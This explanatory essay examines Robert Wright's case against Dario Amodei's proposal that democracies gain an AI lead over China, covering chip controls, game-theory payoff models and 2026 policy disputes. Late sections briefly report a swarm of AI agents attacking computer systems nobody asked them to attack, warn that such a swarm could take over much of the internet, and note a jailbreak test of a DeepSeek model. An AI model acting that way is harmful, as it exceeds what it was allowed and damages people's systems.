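# Robert Wright's objection to Dario Amodei's "entente" of democracies in AI

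## What Amodei proposed in "Machines of Loving Grace"

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in advanced AI and use it to set the terms on which other countries get the technology. The American journalist Robert Wright objected that this way of thinking feeds a cold war with China and makes both war and an AI disaster more likely. Their disagreement is part of a larger argument about whether the United States should try to beat China in AI or reach an agreement with it.

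### Amodei, Wright and some terms

Amodei was a senior research scientist at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, before he joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He left to start Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, which means its charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. Anthropic makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI and Google, so Amodei has a commercial stake in how governments treat AI. He wrote "Machines of Loving Grace" partly because he and his company talk so much about risk that people had taken him for a "doomer". The essay covers health, neuroscience, poverty, peace and governance, and work. It describes a world in which "everything goes right", so it says little about the danger that people lose control of AI systems.

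Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to writing. It can do anything a person can do from a computer, including giving orders to people and running laboratory equipment, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, and the essay is about the five to ten years after it arrives. The definition matters for the politics because a state with sole use of such a workforce would gain far more than a better weapon.

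Wright publishes the Nonzero newsletter, named after his book *Nonzero: The Logic of Human Destiny* (2000). The book borrows a distinction from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a zero-sum game, such as poker, one player's gain is another's loss, while in a non-zero-sum game both can gain or both can lose. Wright's extreme example is the crew of Apollo 13, who would either all get home or all die. He argues that new technologies, from writing to the telegraph, have drawn people into larger and larger non-zero-sum games, some of which now include the whole planet. These games include trade, where everyone can gain, as well as pandemics and nuclear war, where everyone can lose.

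Two states can become enemies even in a non-zero-sum game. One way this happens is through what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look like threats to another, which responds in kind. For example, suppose two states each decide whether to arm. If both hold back, each scores 3, and if both arm, each scores 1. If only one arms, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Neither state is greedy, since each does best when both hold back. But a state that thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* can expect 3*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from arming, so it holds back only when *p* is above one half. If both states' trust is below that level, both arm, and each scores 1 instead of 3.

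### The entente passage, step by step

The proposal takes up two paragraphs of the essay's fourth part, "Peace and governance". It starts from Amodei's view that AI will advance health and prosperity more or less by its nature, but that there is "no strong reason" to expect the same for democracy or peace, because AI can help either side of a conflict. He thinks the technology may even favour autocrats, since it promises better propaganda and surveillance, their main tools. He also points out that American policymakers once believed trade would liberalise China, which "very much didn't happen", and that the internet, which seemed to help democracy at the time of the Arab Spring, may in fact favour authoritarian governments. He concludes that people who want AI to favour democracy and individual rights will have to fight for that outcome.

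The rest of Amodei's argument depends on his next claim, that democracies must have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives so that they can set the terms on which it enters the world. He wants this both to keep authoritarian states from overpowering democracies and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. These goals require different amounts of power. A coalition that only wanted to avoid conquest might settle for enough power to deter an attack, and could perhaps accept an equally strong rival. To change how another government treats its own citizens, the coalition would need leverage over that government, which equal strength doesn't provide.

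Amodei proposed that the coalition gain its lead by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment that makes them. In the AI industry, "scaling" means building bigger models with more computing power, which comes from specialised chips that only a few companies can make. The United States, with help from some allies, had been limiting China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines since October 2022, so restricting adversaries' access would extend an existing policy. In *The Hopium Wars*, a reply published the same month as Amodei's essay, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark called "scaling quickly" code for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can.

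Once it had the lead, the coalition would use a stick and a carrot. The stick is "robust military superiority", achieved with AI. The carrot is a share in AI's benefits, which the coalition would offer to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. In Wright's terms, the stick is zero-sum because two sides can't both be militarily superior. The carrot is non-zero-sum because a cure for a disease is just as useful to one country when another has it too. Amodei plainly cares about non-zero-sum games, since he says early in the essay that people need to be fighting for "some positive-sum outcome where everyone is better off".

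Amodei sees the carrot as "a bit" like Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. The United States gave other countries research reactors, fuel and training for civilian purposes, and they promised not to use the help for weapons. Meanwhile, it kept and enlarged its own nuclear arsenal. In both plans, the side that leads in a dangerous technology shares the useful part and keeps the military part. But Eisenhower's recipients only had to accept limits on what they did with nuclear material, which a dictatorship could do and remain a dictatorship. Amodei's recipients would be backing a campaign to spread democracy. His plan also brings in the main adversaries last, whereas the Soviet Union was a founding member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the inspection body that grew out of Eisenhower's speech.

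As more countries join the coalition, Amodei expects its "worst adversaries" to become isolated, until they are better off taking the same bargain as everyone else. They would "give up competing with democracies" in return for all the benefits and not having to "fight a superior foe". As in an ordinary negotiation, a rival accepts when it expects more from the deal than from holding out. Shared benefits make the deal more attractive, while isolation and military inferiority make holding out less so. With a big enough lead, the coalition could, in principle, get its way without a war.

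If all this works, Amodei writes, the result could "optimistically" be an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved in December of that year, leaving the United States and its allies without a rival of comparable strength. Two years earlier, in his essay "The End of History?", the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had asked whether liberal democracy might be humanity's final form of government. He expected wars and crises to continue, but didn't expect any other system to become a serious alternative. Amodei notes that the triumph of liberal democracy "hasn't happened yet", but in the world he hopes for it does happen, and democracies keep the advantage they had in 1991.

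Amodei also thinks that once democracies control the most powerful AI, it may favour democracy inside every country. Democratic governments could "win the information war" by countering autocrats' propaganda and by offering AI services that autocracies lack the technical ability to block or monitor. He imagines every dissident carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, one of the activists who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. He says that democracies probably wouldn't need to deliver propaganda of their own, because the free flow of information would do much to advance democracy. An authoritarian government weighing the bargain would presumably consider that it would be giving up the contest abroad while a foreign technology helped its opponents at home.

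### The hedges, and what the passage leaves open

Amodei offers the entente tentatively, as his "current guess at the best way" to give democracies an advantage, which might be "even just a temporary one". He says success would take close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, along with "extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick". Elsewhere in the essay he writes that everything in it "could very easily be wrong", and that the triumph of liberal democracy is "perhaps not even likely". These hedges mostly concern whether the strategy will succeed. He says much less about how the attempt might affect relations with rival countries, beyond conceding that the balance of threats and rewards is hard to get right.

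Amodei allows that the democracies' lead may be temporary, but in the sentence right after the one describing the bargain, he hopes they can turn it into a "durable advantage". He doesn't explain how, which leaves a gap in the argument. The most likely reading is that rivals would agree to stop competing while they are behind, and the agreement would outlast the lead. He could also mean that AI will get so good at improving AI that whoever is ahead stays ahead, but a footnote suggests that he wasn't counting on this. He thinks AI will probably help to build better AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because other bottlenecks will limit what extra intelligence can do.

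In the passage, Amodei names neither the United States as the coalition's leader nor China as its target. He writes of "democracies", "authoritarians" and "adversaries". He mentions China a little earlier, in the remark about trade, and says in the same sentence that "we now seem headed for a second Cold War with a resurgent authoritarian bloc". Readers have supplied the names. Tegmark treats the entente in *The Hopium Wars* as an American race against China, and reports that others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) places the "eternal 1991" among plans in which "US-aligned democracies" stay ahead and then press everyone else into a non-proliferation regime, a term Amodei doesn't use. These readings seem fair in substance, because no other authoritarian state has an AI industry comparable to China's, existing chip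 controls mainly target it, and Amodei names it outright in later essays. But his original wording is looser than most summaries of it, and allows for a coalition that the United States doesn't lead.

The strategy is vaguest about its end point, because Amodei doesn't say what China would have to do to "give up competing with democracies". It might only have to stop trying to match the coalition's military AI. It might instead have to stop building powerful AI of its own and rent the coalition's, which would make it dependent on foreigners for what may be the most important input to its economy. Or it might have to give up its claims on Taiwan, its support for other autocracies, or in the end one-party rule. The chances of a peaceful outcome depend heavily on which of these Amodei has in mind, since a government that might accept the first would probably fight before it accepted the last.

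Amodei also doesn't say who would decide which countries count as democracies, what happens to a member that stops being one, or whether a rival has really stopped competing. The last is hard to judge from outside when the work happens on computers. A rival that did stop would have to trust the coalition to keep sharing the benefits, because it would no longer have the means to insist on them. The passage includes no court, treaty or inspectorate to handle these problems. A government in Beijing would ask about them first, though Amodei could hardly have settled them in two paragraphs of a long, mostly medical essay.

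### The RAND paper and *Situational Awareness*

A fuller version of the proposal may have existed. In a footnote, Amodei credits the phrase "entente strategy" to "a forthcoming paper from RAND", which he says lays out roughly the strategy he describes. RAND is an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. A published RAND paper with that title is hard to find. Tegmark also attributes the name to both RAND and Amodei, but doesn't cite a document. The closest published paper may be *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, December 2024), whose four authors include Jason Matheny, then RAND's president. It urges the United States to work with allies to "secure democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI. Any connection between it and the paper in the footnote is a guess.

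RAND's 2025 publications on the subject treat an American lead as one possibility among several. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight futures. One of them, "The New '90s", looks a lot like Amodei's 1991, with centralised development of AGI empowering the United States while others trail behind, according to a summary on Geopolitic.ro (2025). In another, "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, China above all. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, offer six model strategies for the country. It would therefore be a stretch to call the entente RAND's position.

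The word "entente" also appears in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, with roughly the opposite meaning. The paper describes an exercise in which participants had to advise the US government as AGI arrived. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to sacrifice some of the American advantage to reach an "entente", apparently with China. Both uses fit the history of the Entente Cordiale. Britain and France signed it in 1904 to settle old quarrels with each other, and within ten years it had become one side of a world war.

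Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team working on how to control AI smarter than people, had argued for a democratic lead earlier that year. His book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, released in June 2024, predicted AGI as soon as 2027 and said that "the free world's very survival" was at stake, as Lawfare reported. Amodei's two paragraphs call for a lead to protect and spread democracy, but Aschenbrenner also gave safety as a reason. One of his section headings, as given in an Aalborg University reading list, is "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety".

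## Wright's case against the entente

Wright opposed an AI race with China well before Amodei's essay. In *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (2023), he called a cold war between the two AI superpowers "a recipe for apocalypse". He wanted the United States to draw China into a joint effort to guide the technology. He thought this would be as big a change as containment, the policy of hemming in the Soviet Union that the diplomat George Kennan proposed in 1947.

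Wright replied to Amodei in November 2024, after Meta and Anthropic opened their AI models to the American military. Meyer (2024) reported Meta's move in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reported Anthropic's, which surprised people who had assumed that a company so worried about safety must be dovish. In an article, "AI Surrenders to the Military-Industrial Complex", Wright argued that Amodei's essay should have prepared them for this. He read from the article and expanded on it that month in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, a conversation with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He returned to the subject in 2026, in his newsletter and in a book, *The God Test*. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI* that Wright calls Amodei's view of the race a "suicidal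 ideology", though he thinks Amodei is more sincere than most of his peers.

### Pressure and the autocratic bloc

Amodei sees a world divided between democracies and autocracies. Wright thinks governments create this division by acting as if it exists. When the United States puts sanctions on several authoritarian countries, he told Labenz, they turn to one another and start to look like a "monolithic threat". That seems to justify more sanctions, which push them closer together.

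Misperception keeps the cycle going. Americans see the chip controls as protection against what China might do with advanced AI, while Wright says many people in China see them as an attempt to keep a rising power down. In *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, Wright suspects that American policymakers don't realise how threatening the controls look from Beijing. In *The God We Deserve*, a second talk with Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution, from June 2026, he told a story about a plane that China bought from Boeing for its leader, which turned out to have listening devices even in the bedroom. Wright thinks the story is true but isn't certain. It interests him because, by his account, everyone in China has heard it, whereas Labenz never had.

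Wright's remedy is "cognitive empathy", which means working out how the other side sees things without necessarily agreeing or sympathising. Cognitive empathy would help even a hawk, because a government that misjudges how its rival sees a move will also misjudge how the rival responds.

The best reply to Wright is that Beijing's behaviour has causes other than American pressure. He grants that Xi Jinping has concentrated power and that China has sometimes been belligerent towards its neighbours, and both happened after decades of growing trade with the West. Outside pressure also doesn't always hold autocracies together. China and the Soviet Union fell out around 1960, when the United States was hostile to both. But Washington gained most from that split after President Nixon began to deal with China separately, which is roughly what Wright recommends. His claim is easiest to defend in a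 modest form, that American pressure is one of several causes of the bloc and the one Washington controls.

### Does China export its system?

Wright disputes part of the fear behind the entente, that a victorious China would impose its form of government on everyone else. He told Labenz that there is "no evidence" it wants to. In his view, China will do business with anybody and asks in return for trade and votes in international institutions. He thinks Americans are projecting, because their own government tries to remake other countries through sanctions or, as in Iraq, by force.

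Research supports part of this. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019 that Beijing mainly wants a world in which its own kind of rule is safe, and isn't trying to spread it. Xi said in 2017 that China would not "export" its model. But earlier that year he had offered China's path as a new option for developing countries, and Beijing does teach parts of it. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, reported in 2018 that Chinese officials had held training or seminars on managing media and information for representatives of 36 of the 65 countries it studied. China also helped pay for a school in Tanzania that trains members of southern African ruling parties. None of this forces a democracy to become a dictatorship, but it can help a government already moving that way, so "no evidence" is too strong.

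Wright also compares China's and the United States' use of force. In *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026), he imagines a Martian deciding which nation shouldn't dominate AI. The Martian would notice that China hasn't invaded or bombed another country since 1979, while the United States has done so, on average, at least once per president. The contrast is real, but Wright leaves out some deadly fighting at China's borders. Chinese forces fought Vietnam on land through much of the 1980s and killed dozens of Vietnamese at a disputed reef in 1988. A clash in the Himalayas in 2020 killed 20 Indian soldiers.

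The harder problem is that China built this record while a stronger power constrained it, so the record is weak evidence of what China would do with overwhelming superiority. The United States had such superiority after 1991 and used force often. That history is a reason to worry about dominance by either country. Wright takes the worry about American dominance seriously and says he wants a balance in which neither country is "super dominant".

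### The costs of speed

Wright's third argument is that a race speeds up the disruption AI will cause. This would be a problem whatever China intends, and even if AI stays under human control. He expects AI to upset jobs, families, friendships and national security at the same time, and thinks people could adapt to much of this if it came slowly enough. A race also presses companies to release models "without adequate safety tests", and makes regulation harder, because anyone who dislikes a rule can answer "But China!" Kuo reports in *But China!* that Wright considers this phrase the talking point most likely to lead America astray. Wright adds that an authoritarian takeover is most plausible during disorder at home, so a race meant to protect democracy could damage it.

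Labenz had just seen this pressure in a war game about AI in 2027. He played the companies' safety teams and asked the person playing OpenAI to limit the speed of development. The player refused, saying that China would then win. A four-hour game is poor evidence of what real executives would do, but the players had been told to imitate them, and nobody seems to have found the answer odd.

One reply to Wright is that American companies would race each other even if China didn't exist. Anthropic pointed to its competitors when it loosened its safety policy in February 2026. Amodei also hopes powerful AI will bring decades of medical progress within a few years, and if development slowed, people would die waiting for it. Wright could accept both points and still say that fear of China blocks rules that might slow all the companies together. His argument is stronger against speed for its own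 sake than against a country that wants a lead so that it has time to be careful.

A simple game shows why these shared harms matter so much to his case. Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or to pace themselves, and racing by either may do damage across borders. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better.

| What the countries do | No shared harm | Any racing costs each country 2 |
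|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2 for the racer, −1 for the other |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without shared harm, racing is always the better choice. A country that races gets 4 instead of 3 if the other paces, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, though both would get 3 if they paced. Promises to pace don't help, because each country would gain by breaking its own.

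The shared harm turns the game into a security dilemma, in which a country's best choice depends on whether it trusts its rival to pace. Pacing is now the best response to a rival that paces, with a payoff of 3 rather than 2, but racing is still the best response to a rival that races, with a payoff of 0 rather than −1. A country should therefore pace if it puts the chance *p* that its rival will pace above one half. More generally, if the harm to each country from racing is *c*, pacing is better when *p* is above 1/*c*. A harm of 4 lowers the threshold to one in four. This fits Wright's hope that countries will find it easier to cooperate as AI becomes more frightening.

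A China hawk could accept the game but change one payoff. If falling behind means subjugation, the country that paces alone might get −5 instead of −1, and *p* would have to be above five in six. Wright's third argument therefore depends on his second, because the less he can show that a dominant China would leave others alone, the more trust his third argument requires.

Max Tegmark reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In *The Hopium Wars*, he argues that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, which makes the entente a "suicide race" where both sides lose massively if either one finishes. In terms of the table, the shared loss is so large that it hardly matters whose values the winner holds. Wright doesn't rule out such a catastrophe, but his case would still hold if engineers solved the control problem, while Tegmark's mostly wouldn't.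 Tegmark's plan also requires less trust at the start. He wants each country, for its own sake, to adopt safety standards that allow "tool AI" (controllable systems built for specific goals) and hold back AGI until someone can show that it's safe. The two governments would cooperate afterwards. Wright is less sure that the useful and dangerous parts of AI separate so cleanly, since a system that helps cure diseases might also help someone build a bioweapon. A reader commenting on Tegmark's essay points to another source of disagreement, which is whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears authoritarian rule more could accept much of Tegmark's reasoning and still want to race.

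### The offer and who would be making it

Wright finds Amodei "alarmingly vague" about what China would have to do. He reads out the phrase "give up competing with democracies" and asks what it means, since China should surely be free to compete economically. Labenz asks whether the Chinese government would survive the deal. The complaint is as much practical as moral, because a threat meant to make someone act has to come with an assurance that complying will end the threat, as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in his work on Cold War bargaining. If the Chinese government can't tell what would satisfy the coalition, it may assume that only its own removal would.

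Wright concedes that the passage was short and that Amodei "didn't have time to do a whole argument". But Amodei wants the coalition to start restricting China's chips and building military superiority straight away, so China would be under pressure for years before it learned what it would have to concede for relief. A defender could say that nobody publishes final terms years before a negotiation and that vagueness leaves room to settle for less, which would be a good answer if the coalition were only preparing to talk.

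Wright also doubts that the United States could carry out the plan. He told Labenz that it would have to spend years making China hate it and then convince China that "we're nice guys". He thinks American policy is too changeable for that, since the president can change every four years. He also thinks the country uses force too readily to be trusted with dominance, and cites the wars in Vietnam and Iraq, neither of which he considers a real threat to the United States. An essay quoted in New Savanna's *A Confluence of Crazies* (2026) also cites the arms the United States supplied for Israel's war in Gaza and its "economic strangulation" of Cuba.

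Events in early 2026 gave Wright more material for his case. Anthropic was already a willing defence contractor and, according to Platformer, had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, under a $200 million contract. The Pentagon then demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Amodei wanted explicit guarantees against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and said he could not "in good conscience" agree without them, Fortune (2026) reported. In late February the Trump administration said the whole federal government would stop using Anthropic's technology. It also said it would label the company a "supply-chain risk", which would bar Pentagon contractors from using that technology in their military work.

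Many people treated Amodei as a hero for this. Wright gave him credit for showing "some spine", but argued in the NonZero Newsletter that he wasn't the hero they were looking for. Amodei had written the month before that fully autonomous weapons have "legitimate uses in defending democracy", and objected that they weren't yet reliable. Anthropic also didn't object when the military used Claude in an attack on Venezuela, which Wright considers plainly illegal. Some people mistook an employee's question about how the military had used Claude for a protest. Wright would have accepted the Pentagon's wording if "lawful" had covered international as well as American law, but he found nobody in the foreign policy establishment raising the point.

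The dispute weakens the case for the entente, apart from what it shows about Amodei's own views. His plan depends on AI companies and democratic governments working closely together, and on the leading democracy using its power better than an autocracy would. But in this dispute the government punished a company for asking for two limits, one of them on the government's spying on its own citizens.

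Amodei's defenders can draw the opposite lesson. Scientific American quotes his rule that Anthropic will support national defence except in ways "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", and he kept to it despite serious consequences. It's hard to imagine the head of a Chinese AI company defying the army in public like that. A commenter on Wright's piece made the related point that arms races are real, and people who refuse to take part may end up with no influence over them. But Amodei still wants AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries", according to his statement in the dispute, which Forever Wars quotes in *America Doesn’t Make Oppenheimers Like We Used To*.

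Someone worried about unchecked power need not choose between American and Chinese dominance. The writer Sebastian Mallaby, in an interview carried by the Council on Foreign Relations, says that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might be stabilising. He points out that the United States, the only country to have dropped atomic bombs, did so when no other country had them.

### What Wright would do instead

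Wright told Labenz in 2024 that he had an alternative, though he called it "vague, unfortunately." He would start with the relationship between the United States and China, trying to make China feel less like an enemy, and leave the details of an AI agreement for later. If the United States were dealing with Britain instead, he says, nobody would doubt that the two governments could work something out, even though AI is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

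Wright thinks the United States should no longer make good relations with China depend on how China governs itself. He calls the treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, "horrible", but says the United States has no leverage over it and that even targeted sanctions have put innocent Uyghurs out of work. He would return to the spirit of the United Nations Charter, which he reads as mainly about attacks across borders.

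He would then set aside the dispute over Taiwan for a while. China would promise not to invade the island or stage threatening military displays for the rest of the president's term. In return, the president would stop sending Taiwan weapons and try to prevent provocative visits, such as Nancy Pelosi's when she was speaker of the House. The two sides would also agree on rules for the disputed waters near the Philippines.

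They would turn to AI only then. Wright imagines inspectors in data centres and regular exchanges of credible data, but he thinks formal checks won't be enough. He would also rely on what he calls "organic transparency", the knowledge countries pick up about each other when their businesspeople, scientists and performers mix all the time. During the Cold War, he says, Americans were fairly sure that France and Britain weren't secretly plotting against them, partly because they had so much contact. He would keep any global governance as decentralised as possible, since a world government that turned totalitarian would have no rivals left to check it.

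Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Wright for *Scaling Laws*, objected that even the most extreme hawks would like to cooperate with China. They doubt that any institution could make cooperation safe, and Wright says little about what such an institution would look like. Bayesian Investor's review *The God Test* (2026) admires the book but wishes it gave some detail about policy.

Organic transparency is the most original part of the plan, and probably the least reliable. Labenz points out that Europe's scientists wrote to each other constantly before 1914, which didn't prevent the First World War. Friendly governments can also keep secrets from each other. In the 1960s Israel hid its nuclear weapons programme from the United States, even while American inspectors were visiting the reactor. Contact between scientists might well reveal the general direction of a country's research, and it would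 make a large secret project harder to staff. It's much less likely to reveal what a particular data centre is being used to train, which is what a worried government would most want to know.

The Taiwan bargain has a legal problem, because the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits the United States to making defensive weapons available to the island. Wright also thinks the United States is too changeable to manage dominance wisely under the entente, and it may be too changeable to keep this bargain, which would expire with the president's term. Wright answers that the attempt risks little, and that if China refuses, "fine. You tried." That is true of the talks but less true of the arms freeze, since Taiwan couldn't quickly make up for years of missed deliveries if China agreed and then broke its word.

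## Does a lead buy safety? The defences and Wright's rejoinders

In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to lead in AI so that they could defend themselves and spread their system. He has since put more weight on the reason Aschenbrenner gave, that a lead over China would leave time to make AI safe. If that is right, the chip controls that Wright blames for intensifying the race might instead let American companies slow down.

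Neither Amodei nor Anthropic seems to have answered Wright by name. The direct replies come from people who have talked with him: Alan Rozenshtein, Jordan Schneider and Ryan Fedasiuk. Schneider, who runs the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, and Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China, have argued with Wright on his podcast. Schneider also conducted the interview in which Amodei first explained the safety argument in public.

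### How Amodei's position changed

In February 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the best American ones, Schneider asked Amodei on ChinaTalk how someone who had warned about races for years had come to support chip controls. Amodei said the two views fit together. He argued that if the United States and China are evenly matched, neither can slow down without falling behind, and opponents of any safety law can say that China will jump ahead. He called that argument "absolutely correct". But he said a country two years ahead could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead.

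A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up uses up the time a careful developer needs, so Amodei preferred chip controls, though he conceded that the plan "may be futile". He had little hope of a deal with Beijing. He said a law can bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but nothing comparable binds two hostile states. Treaties might make things "10% safer", which he thought worth having. He thought only very strong evidence of a threat to everyone would achieve more, and he told people who wanted a pause that their first job was to find that evidence.

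Amodei kept to this plan in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", where he proposed that democracies deny autocracies chips for a few years and use the time gained to build AI carefully. The same month, with the Trump administration about to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, he compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose view falls between Amodei's and Wright's, supported the chip controls in *On The Adolescence of Technology* but didn't think "an aggressively adversarial framing" would lead to good outcomes.

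By the autumn Amodei had changed his mind about speed, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed that AI companies admit independent evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

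Amodei didn't change his mind about chips. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that in his September essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He still rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He and Wright now agree that AI is moving too fast and that Washington should talk to Beijing, but they disagree about whether the United States should be trying to widen its lead in the meantime.

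### Would a Chinese lead be worse than a race?

Amodei's defenders can grant that a race is dangerous and still prefer racing to losing. Anthropic's paper *2028*, released in May 2026, makes this case most fully. Repression has always needed people to carry it out, the paper argues, but AI could do the work instead. A new military capability could also reach the field within weeks of a new model. Anthropic cites its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure.

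Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting around a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. That test concerns misuse by people, though, and a model that refuses bad requests may still act on its own in ways its makers didn't intend. Amodei wrote in the September essay that US companies are "carefully preventing" such risks, but Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, points out that the swarm that alarmed Amodei was American.

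Wright replies partly that China has shown little wish to impose its system on others. He also wants neither country to dominate, so evidence that a dominant China would be dangerous doesn't count against his position. It is a reason for the United States not to stop while China continues, but he isn't proposing that either. The defence answers Wright only if rough equality is itself dangerous, which Anthropic believes. Its bad scenario for 2028 includes a China that is merely close behind the United States, because companies in both countries would then rush to release their models and both governments would hesitate to regulate them.

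It's also unclear what counts as a lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but points out that one country might have the best model while the other has more robots or uses AI in more of its factories. A lead matters only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of treating AI as hard to control in American hands and obedient in Chinese ones. That is a little unfair, because Amodei warns that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, as well as use it to dominate others.

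Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the newsletter ChinAI, has a related objection. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have gained power from technologies such as electricity more by spreading them through the whole economy, which takes decades, than by inventing them first. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* lists seven "unfounded assumptions" in Anthropic's paper. The first is that transformative AI will arrive within two years, so only what governments do in that time will decide the competition. Ding notes that Amodei had published a similar pair of scenarios in January 2025.

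Ding's doubts about the date look weaker after a summer in which AI began to speed up its own development. His doubts about the window are harder to dismiss, since Anthropic itself says the competition has no finish line and counts the spread of AI through the economy as one of its "fronts". Anthropic thinks the window still matters because a lead can compound. More computing power allows more experiments, which produce better methods, and the gap widens as AI takes over more of the research. This is a reason the 2024 essay didn't give for thinking a temporary lead might become a lasting one, but it also gives China a strong reason not to let the lead grow.

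### How much care a lead allows

In the 2013 paper "Racing to the Precipice", Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of the link between leads and safety. Two teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Cutting safety makes a team faster, so its score is its capability plus 1 − *s*, and the higher score wins. The winner's AI then causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − *s*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, meaning how much it minds the other side winning.

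Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by *d*. To overtake, the follower must lower its safety below *s* − *d*, so it can expect at most about *s* − *d* from winning. If the leader wins, the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only when *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the follower a reason to lower its own safety and overtake.

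With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5. If only its lead changes, widening to 0.3, it can maintain 0.75, which is Amodei's argument. But if the measures that widened the lead also double the enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.375, lower than at the start, which is close to Wright's argument. The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that the winner takes everything, but it suggests that neither man's case is complete without an estimate of what worries the other.

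America's actual lead over China in 2026 was short. In May, Anthropic put it at "at least several months", while AI Futures Project's *why america wins* puts the big American and Chinese companies "within a year or so of each other". Amodei's example in 2025 assumed a two-year lead. Anthropic hopes that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on Chinese copying of American models could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

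In the September essay, Amodei writes that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. But according to Shultz, he also says that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, since otherwise China would pull ahead. A lead of several months is too short to allow a slowdown of a year or two. That would require either a much bigger lead, which may not arrive in time, or for China to slow down as well.

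The measures Amodei proposed in November are smaller. The main one is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimates are uncertain, and they assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A six-month lead could absorb such a delay, though a five-month delay would leave only one month of it. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait, which Lifland expects would gain two to four weeks if it stayed in force as AI progress accelerated.

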